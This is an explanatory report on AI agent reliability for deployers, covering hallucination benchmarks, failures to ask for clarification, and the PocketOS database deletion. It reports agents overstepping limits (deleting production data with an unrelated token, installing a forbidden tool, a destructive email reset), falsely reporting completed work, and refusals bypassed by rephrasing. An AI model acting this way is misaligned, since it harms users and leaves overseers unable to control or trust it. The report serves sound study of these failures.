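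Post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, which show that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. GPT-4 is an old model, but the researchers' tests of newer models also suggest overconfidence. They told four models from late 2025 the penalty for wrong answers. At confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

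A negative score here means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right when the instructions called for more than 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% were right when they called for more than 90%. A deployer that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into an agent's instructions shouldn't expect 90% of the answers to be right.

### How often models give false answers

The four models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each, using default settings. They published scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers:

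| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 mainly because it answered fewer questions. When it answered, it was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with about 47% for GPT-5. A supplier that quotes only accuracy, or only the number of errors, leaves out how many questions the model didn't answer.

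These rates are high partly because the questions are obscure. One is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna, the nineteenth-century Mexican leader, was vice president.

 

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) presents the findings. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches and collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

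In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. For 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Not all of these errors were hallucinations, since some repeated old web pages, but either kind can cause a voter to miss a deadline.

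McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR, the US public broadcaster, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface software uses to reach a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that its internal comparison had found similar results through the API and the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

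Anthropic's objection is fair as to what visitors to Claude's website see. It is less reassuring for deployers, who often build agents on the API. If the website has safeguards that the API lacks, a deployer has to supply its own.

The models' ranking also changed between the two tests. Claude gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on SimpleQA, but more than ChatGPT on voting. The questions differed, and the products and model versions may have too, so a general benchmark is a poor way to choose a model for a particular job. The grading method also matters. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The nonprofit's study found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers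 across all its questions.

### False statements in an agent's work

An agent turns a model's text into commands, so a false statement can do harm before anyone reads it. For example, the model may invent a tool argument, which is a value the agent supplies when it calls a tool. Suppose a guest asks a hotel's agent to "move my booking to Friday" without giving a booking number. A chatbot could ask for the number, but the command to change a booking has a required field for it, and the model may fill that field with a plausible number.

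The hotel's software will reject a number that doesn't exist, but it may accept one that belongs to another guest. Wrong dates and amounts are harder to catch because almost any value is valid. In their review, Albayaydh and colleagues list wrong tool calls among the recurring failures. They also found that adding more software around a model does not consistently make an agent more reliable, so a deployer should test whether each new check helps.

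An agent can also invent a result. Suppose a guest asks for a wheelchair-accessible room, the search for one times out, and the agent replies that the room is reserved. This is easier to detect than a chatbot's invention, because the program that runs the agent can record what each tool returned. Staff or ordinary software can check each statement in the reply against that record, which here would show a timeout and no reservation.

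The third form is a false report that work is finished. The agent's closing message is generated text, so it can be false even when the log is accurate. Ordinary grading may encourage this. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, runs a coding agent's work against a set of tests. An agent scores zero whether it admits it couldn't fix the program or submits a broken fix and calls it finished. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, but their experiments covered factual questions, so the effect on agents' reports is an inference.

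The Berkeley taxonomy gives some indirect evidence, since it includes stopping too early and incomplete checking, either of which can lead to a false report of success. But the researchers labelled the agents' conduct, not whether their closing messages were true, and the models were old. The SimpleQA figures don't transfer to a booking agent either, because it should read facts from a database rather than recall them from training.

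A deployer can measure false completion reports by comparing them with its own records. Suppose the hotel's agent handles 200 jobs and reports 180 as done and 20 as unfinished, but the database shows that 9 of the 180 are also unfinished. Then 5% of its reports of success are false, which is the figure a manager reading those reports needs. The agent also reported 9 of its 29 failures, or 31%, as successes, which matters if the hotel relies on the agent to report its failures. If an agent rarely fails, few of its reports of success will be false even if it reports most of its failures as successes.

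### What retrieval, abstention and checking remove

Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. It helps directly with facts that were rare or absent in training, such as the hotel's refund deadline, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. It doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing, and it may not help with miscalculations.

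In the voting study, 13.9% of October's voting answers were wrong or outdated, even though the services gave about ten citations per answer over the whole study. The wording of a question also affected which sources the services cited. When the researchers asked about attacks on candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while partisan outlets and social media gained share. A hotel can avoid much of this by limiting its agent to a few documents, provided that someone keeps them current.

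Abstention removes errors, but it also removes some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Correct answers also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

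Most of the remaining errors are ones that a model makes consistently, so asking it again won't expose them. About a third of the wrong answers from the first three models passed the check, compared with about two-thirds of Claude's, perhaps because Claude had already declined many of the questions it was unsure about. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one. An agent would have to run it before acting, because repeating an action such as a refund could send the money twice.

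Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer also helps and is cheaper. When each wrong answer lost one point, stating this rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the consistency check raised the scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26.

Refusals can be unreliable in ordinary use. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, and all five declined at first. Bot Mutiny reports that telling them the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals, and that after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit such answers and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a reasonable point about voters, but a deployer's customers will also rephrase a question when they don't get an answer.

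Agents can also fail to answer some customers more often than others. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A business that counted only false answers would miss this difference.

Some services are designed to abstain from answering certain questions. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that from about 2 February 2026 Google's AI replaced many written answers about elections with lists of links. A list of links contains fewer statements that could be false, but voters have to find the answer themselves. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, its response cited accuracy and fewer hallucinations, and also described the change as making search easier to monetise. This explanation may itself be a hallucination, so it is poor evidence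 of Google's motives.

An independent check compares an answer with something other than the model that produced it. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about its author's life, then tested how well models could detect known hallucinations. The best checkers reached an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of false statements caught. If both were 93%, a checker would miss 7 of every 100 false statements, and 7 of every 100 alarms would be mistaken. That is a good result, but the test was small and covered only one person's biography. For a hotel, the most dependable check is usually its own database, which can confirm a booking or a refund without relying on any model.

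### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pretrained model must hallucinate on some arbitrary facts if it meets a statistical calibration condition, whatever its architecture and however clean its data. The theorem covers only models that meet this condition, so it does not rule out building a model that avoids false statements.

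One reason is its definition of hallucination. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework has no independent notion of truth, and a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper by Kalai, Vempala and others avoids this problem by working with errors directly.

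That paper also limits the claim to base models. It notes that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, by having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable for language models in general, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

This is consistent with the theorem. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure produces "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so it no longer meets the calibration condition, which measures how closely the model's output matches that text. Deployers measure a different kind of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy, and a model can have this kind without meeting the theorem's condition.

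The reply shows that a model without hallucinations is possible, but not that it would be useful. To abstain at the right moments, a model must recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the four models tested in 2026 did this poorly at high thresholds. OpenAI itself expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite other theoretical work, which finds that for broad classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

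The more a deployer asks an agent to do, therefore, the harder it is to eliminate errors. A hotel that wants its refund policy quoted correctly every time can have ordinary software insert the approved text. If it also wants the agent to answer guests' other questions, it will have to accept some false answers, some unnecessary refusals, or both.

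## Failure to ask and over-literal reading of instructions

An agent can have every fact right and still do the wrong thing because it misunderstood what someone wanted. Suppose a manager tells the hotel's agent to "cancel the Weber booking" when two guests have that name. The agent can find both bookings in the database, but it can't tell from the database which one the manager meant.

### Three errors that look alike

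When an agent cancels a booking that it should have left alone, the log may look much the same whichever of these errors it made:

- Acting on a guess: the manager wrote "cancel the Weber booking", and the agent picked one of the two.
- Over-literal reading: the manager wrote "cancel every booking with no card on file", meaning abandoned online reservations, and the agent also cancelled a wedding party that pays by invoice.
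- Overriding a stated limit: the manager wrote "free up ten rooms, but don't touch confirmed bookings". Only eight rooms could be freed that way, so the agent cancelled two confirmed bookings to reach ten.

Each error needs a different remedy. The agent could have avoided the mistake about Weber by asking a question. The instruction about cards had no obvious gap to ask about, so the agent needed to know why the instruction was given or look at the bookings before cancelling them. The manager had already ruled out what the agent did with the ten rooms, so software that blocks changes to confirmed bookings would have helped more than another question.

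Users report all of these errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the model was a cause in 168. In 50, the model understood the task but went beyond its scope, and in 38 it ignored an explicit instruction. In some cases, the software had shortened a long session and removed instructions from the text the model could see, which a better model alone can't fix. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studies user reports about delegated work and finds that 13.0% involved a broken instruction and 11.5% a departure from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. Like incident databases, these reports show the mix of failures, not how often agents fail.

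### Why agents guess

Training partly explains why agents fail to ask. Developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to work out when to ask one, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out. If training also rewards finished tasks, it favours guessing over asking, just as most benchmarks favour a guess over "I don't know". Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, blame rewards of this kind for agents' bias towards action. They didn't test this by retraining a model, but *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) offers some support. It reports that a mid-sized model became better at judging when to ask for help after being rewarded for well-chosen questions.

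Benchmarks have done little to correct agents' habit of not asking questions, because most provide nobody to ask. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with the five most similar ones. Four gave the agent no further input from the user and the fifth sent only scripted messages, so a developer could top any of those five rankings with an agent that never asks a question.

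Agents also lack much of what employees learn about a workplace. A receptionist learns that wedding parties pay by invoice, but an agent has only the information its instructions and tools provide. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent working with customer records in which some consents to marketing were blank or unconfirmed. When the instructions stated the purpose of the work, the agent rejected the doubtful records. In one run it also excluded three customers whose consent had no date, which was stricter than its instructions required. The agent could evidently judge the records well, but this ability affected the results only when it had been told the purpose.

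Real instructions are often vague. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 14,902 candidate instructions from the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Only 58.6% were both explicit and specific enough to act on.

### What happens when details go missing

Researchers measure how much asking helps by removing details from a task that agents can do, then comparing agents that may ask for those details with agents that may not. An influential early example is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A model rewrote 500 well-described software problems as short summaries, leaving out details such as code and error messages. Coding agents then worked under three conditions: with the full description, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full description and would answer questions.

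Asking helped every model. With answers to its questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures include problems the agents could solve from the summary alone, so the answers restored a smaller share of the performance lost to the missing details. The researchers had to make asking compulsory in this test because the models otherwise hardly ever asked.

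In a separate test, the agents received either a full description or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries when the prompt merely allowed questions, and 18% when the prompt stressed that they were critical to success. With the stronger prompt, it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full descriptions. But Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even with that prompt, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly all the summaries and full descriptions alike. A deployer therefore can't assume that adding "ask if unsure" to the instructions will make an agent ask only when it needs to.

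These models are old, but later ones have similar problems. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and ran newer models with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The results below are for four of the models on the 100 tasks that required agents to use a range of online tools, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

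| Model | All details given | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first column is high partly because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models could do. Asking recovered more than half of the loss for Opus, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet, but no model recovered all of it. How often models asked also varied with the type of task, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked on coding tasks.

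*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 516 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a shirt when the user had bought several. Some tasks required the agent to ask a clarifying question, and others required it to report that a request was impossible or to get approval before an expensive step. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, but its success rate rose to 78.1% when it had all the user's information from the start and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to answer. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in getting information from the user, not in operating the apps.

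In that study, agents asked every necessary question in successful runs, but only 37% to 40% of them in failed runs. Some agents noticed a gap and invented a detail to fill it. Others asked vague questions, or got a useful answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. Asking more questions did not reliably raise success.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, on simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Stripe. When a task depended on a detail only the user knew, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. That rate is high for current models, but it should be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without help.

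### Which gaps agents notice

Agents are more likely to ask about some gaps than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that run a model's loop and tools. The researchers removed the goal from some tasks, background information from others, and limits on what the agent could do from a third group. They did not answer the agents' questions, but used the same agent's results on the complete task to estimate what answers would have achieved.

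| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row matters most to a deployer. When nobody mentioned the limits, agents finished as many tasks as before but almost always broke the limits, and they asked so rarely that answers would hardly have helped. The 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience, since the agents had no way of knowing some of the rules they broke. The first row is more encouraging, because agents that knew the limits kept to them 98.7% of the time. If a hotel's agent must never read guests' medical notes, the hotel needs to tell it, because the agent is unlikely to ask.

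Agents are also more likely to miss a gap in their instructions when vague words cover it. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confidently make wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap obvious. Huang and colleagues found that agents were less successful when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. For goals, however, they estimated the opposite when agents' questions were answered. The two studies are compatible because a missing goal does more damage than an ambiguous one if nobody can reply, but is also more likely to prompt a useful question.

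An unclear target may be the most dangerous gap in an instruction. Ji and colleagues, motivated partly by incidents such as the deletion of PocketOS's production database, wrote 2,208 versions of instructions for routine software operations. When agents acted, they hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time if the instruction named the exact target, and 75.1% of the time if it used an ambiguous phrase like "the old one". Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better.

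How often a model asks also depends on the harness. In the same study, one model asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's own harness and in 10.5% of runs in another. The researchers suspect that the first harness made asking easier, perhaps by including a tool for it. A deployer that changes the harness should therefore test again, even if it keeps the same model.

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing detail at fixed points in a run. On tool-use tasks without a clear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks with no clarification and on 78% when it came a tenth of the way through. The figure was 50% when clarification came 30% of the way through, and clarification at 70% no longer helped. Information about where to find data remained useful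 until about halfway. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense, because a wrong goal spoils every later step, while an agent may find missing data by itself.

In a separate set of sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, on average first asking 43% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A hotel therefore has reason to have its agent confirm what a group booking is for before it starts moving guests between rooms.

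### Following the words against the purpose

Over-literal reading stems from what AI researchers call specification gaming, where a system satisfies the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. An agent's stated objective is often a sentence written in a hurry by someone who doesn't know the whole situation.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. Asking the owner might not help, because the owner doesn't know the payments went through either, so the agent has to read the records.

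The researchers built 64 tasks of this type, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The initial instruction never covered more than two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received complete instructions. Most failures occurred because the agents didn't use the available evidence. For example, an agent fixed the case that the user had reported but missed the general rule, or never opened the record that would have shown what was required.

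Such sparse instructions make the loss larger than it would be in most offices, but the problem is common. The researchers also examined 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which the agent could have inferred from the project itself.

Prompt wording can reduce the problem. When the researchers told the agent to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as complete, scores rose by 16 to 34 points but remained well below those for complete instructions. A hotel could tell its agent the purpose of a task and have it list the affected bookings before it cancels any, so that staff could see the wedding party on the list.

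*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can respond literally and disproportionately when people push them. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a laboratory, where the agents had email accounts, chat and broad control of their own machines. In one case, an agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox containing its fictional owner's Social Security number and bank details. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for "the SSN in the email", but when the stranger asked for the whole email instead, it sent it with the number and bank details included.

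In another case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed, then agreed again when Ash asked for confirmation, and Ash carried out the reset. It lost access to its email and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

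Ash asked before acting, but it asked the wrong person: the researcher who approved the reset owned neither the agent nor the email account. The owner, who had to reinstall the system, learned of the reset only afterwards. A hotel's agent would make the same mistake if it checked with one guest before cancelling another guest's room. A rule that requires an agent to ask before acting therefore has to specify who may give approval.

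These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and the software was at an early stage with few restrictions. They also noticed the opposite tendency in ordinary work, where the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when an owner had told them to act independently.

### Overriding a stated limit

An agent may also break a limit that it has acknowledged. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with general instructions to be resourceful and improve its system. Its user told it not to install a particular tool. The agent acknowledged the order but later installed the tool anyway. When questioned, it said the benefits were so high that they "surely" invalidated the order. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the log does show that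 general encouragement prevailed over a specific prohibition.

Some of these departures are harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the example of a model that does simple arithmetic itself although its instructions require a calculator. If the answer is right, the user may even welcome the time saved. But a long prompt mixes advice with rules that the agent must obey, and developers have no clear way to mark the difference.

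In 30.6% of the failures on *MultiVerse* tasks with extra instructions, the agent achieved the required outcome but broke an instruction about how to do so. The researchers had designed those instructions to cause failures, which helps to explain why the result looks so much worse than the 98.7% compliance in *AM-Bench*. Such failures are another reason to read the log of a run that ended well, since a manager who sees only that ten rooms are free will not notice the two guests whose bookings were cancelled.

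### When to ask and when to act

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so the deployer needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. The simplest rule is to ask when

p × C > c

where p is the chance that the agent has misread the instruction, C is the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has the wrong Weber, and interrupting the manager costs €5 of working time. If the wrong cancellation would cost €2,000, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × €2,000 = €200, so the agent should ask. If the mistake would cost only €20, the expected loss is €2, and the agent should go ahead.

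Under the same rule, asking is worthwhile once the agent's doubt exceeds c/C. This threshold is 0.25% for the €2,000 mistake, so the agent should ask even when it is almost sure, and 25% for the €20 mistake. A single instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would produce too few questions about expensive mistakes and too many about cheap ones.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version of this idea, in which the agent weighs the expected benefit of a user's answer against the effort of answering. Across four types of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

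The simple rule assumes that a question always prevents the mistake. If it prevents only a share r of such mistakes, asking is worthwhile when p × r × C > c. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost €80, and asking costs €5. Asking is worthwhile if the manager always knows the answer, because it saves €8 on average, but not if the manager knows only half the time, because it then saves €4. The agent should also look for the answer itself if that costs less than asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It learned about as much from the user as Qwen 3 Coder did, with an average of four questions instead of six.

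The decision whether to ask should account for delay, since the popular class may fill up while Alice is asleep. It should also account for the harm a mistake would do to the guest and to outsiders, as well as to the hotel. If the hotel counts only its own losses, its agent will ask too rarely.

The probability of a misreading, p, is the hardest number to obtain because an overconfident model will underestimate it. A hotel can estimate it better by counting how often the agent has misread similar requests in trials.

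Agents don't reliably apply such a rule on their own. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same operation in a contained setting and in a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. The agents acted in 65.5% of the contained cases and 64.0% of the shared ones, so the potential harm made almost no difference. They may respond more to how much a question would inconvenience the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, compared with 266 when they told it that the user was waiting to help. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a deployer would be wise to tell the agent how much harm a mistake could do as well, or to fix in ordinary software which actions require a question.

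### The cost of asking too often

With the busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 53% fewer questions, but its gain from asking fell by only about 35%, so the questions it dropped helped less on average than the ones it kept. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 percentage points from asking on the tool-use tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. An automated judge found at least one unnecessary question in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions.

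*HiL-Bench* treats asking too many questions as just as bad as asking too few, and notes that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. People may also stop reading the questions or turn them off, though the evidence for this is thinner. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and that the company introduced a more automatic mode in response to approval fatigue.

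That figure is consistent with people approving requests without reading them, but it would also be high if 93% of the requests were sensible. Permission requests are also easier to answer without thinking than questions like "Which Weber did you mean?", which need a specific answer. A better test would include known mistakes among the requests and count how many people approve.

Making an agent ask more selectively is hard. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose training that rewards both the choice of when to ask and the quality of the question.

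A deployer can measure both kinds of mistake by taking 100 past requests, removing a necessary detail from half of them, and counting how many requests in each half the agent asks about. Suppose the hotel's agent asks about 40 of the 50 incomplete requests and 10 of the 50 complete ones. Incomplete requests are usually rarer in practice, so a larger share of the agent's questions will be needless than in the test. If 50 of the next 1,000 requests are incomplete, the agent will ask 40 useful questions and 190 needless ones at the same rates, which makes more than four in five needless.

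Asking may still save money. At €5 each, the 230 questions cost €1,150. If the agent would have guessed wrong in half of the 40 useful cases, at €200 a mistake, the questions prevent €4,000 in mistakes. But this depends on staff reading the 230th question as carefully as the first. If the agent asked about only 3% of complete requests, as Claude Sonnet 4 did at its best, there would be about 29 needless questions instead of 190, and most of the questions would be worth answering.

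## Choosing precautions and judging whether they were enough

Even an agent that asks good questions will sometimes act wrongly without asking, so a deployer needs precautions that don't depend on its asking. If someone sues over the result, a court will compare those precautions with the standard of care, which is what a reasonable deployer would have done. Inexperience is a poor excuse for falling short of that standard. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a hotel using its first agent can expect much the same treatment. But the standard doesn't require perfection, and courts judge a defendant by what people knew before the accident.

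Few courts have applied this standard to agents, and IMDA's working group expected disputes over whether a company had met it. A deletion at an American software company in April 2026 is a good test case because both the deployer and its hosting company published detailed accounts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, it was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor's maker was the system provider and Anthropic was the developer. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

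Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

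The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system ran it without requiring confirmation. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database that PocketOS's clients depended on, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

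Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS and its clients still lost a weekend to emergency work.

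When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. It also cited a rule in its instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion went through Railway's API instead, so the rule, read literally, didn't forbid it.

Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's side in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had created the broadest kind, although Railway's website hadn't made it obvious which to pick.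 Both may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted limits on what a token could do. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database, even if PocketOS needed it only for domains.

### The deployer's choices in order

The deployer first has to decide whether the task needs an agent. Ordinary software is safer for a job with fixed steps, such as adding a web domain. An agent makes more sense when the steps vary and staff can easily check and reverse the result. PocketOS chose well by that measure, because mistakes in a staging copy should do little harm, but the agent could reach the live system from the copy.

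The next precaution is to test the agent on the deployer's own cases, including cases in which something is broken. PocketOS could have run the agent in an isolated copy of its system with the wrong password and watched what it did. That might have shown the agent looking for other credentials, but only if someone had thought of the test and the agent had misbehaved during it. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 500 jobs, a deployer needs about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Other precautions have to limit the damage from failures this rare.

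Least access, which means giving an agent only the data and permissions its task requires, would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token out of every file the agent could read, and Railway could have offered a token that only managed domains. Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, and Railway's unclear website makes that easier to believe. Even so, a company that leaves a working credential where an agent can find it is relying on the agent not to use it.

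Deployers can also be wrong about how separate a test copy is. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds in September 2026, although its instructions limited it to a test copy. A link between Windows folders had led the agent to misjudge where the copy ended.

If an agent must be able to delete things, the deployer can try to make deletion reversible. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its website, but the older API route that the agent used had no delay. Railway added one within days. If it had been in place earlier, PocketOS could have undone the deletion almost at once.

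PocketOS couldn't have changed Railway's API, but it could have kept its own backup with another company, where no Railway token could access it. A nightly copy would have limited the loss to about a day of bookings. Crane criticises Railway for storing backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The criticism of the design is fair, but the warning also weakens PocketOS's position, because PocketOS could have read it. A separate copy did save the work of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross reports that Claude deleted Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes on 4 November 2026 while renumbering pages, and that Dropbox still had earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

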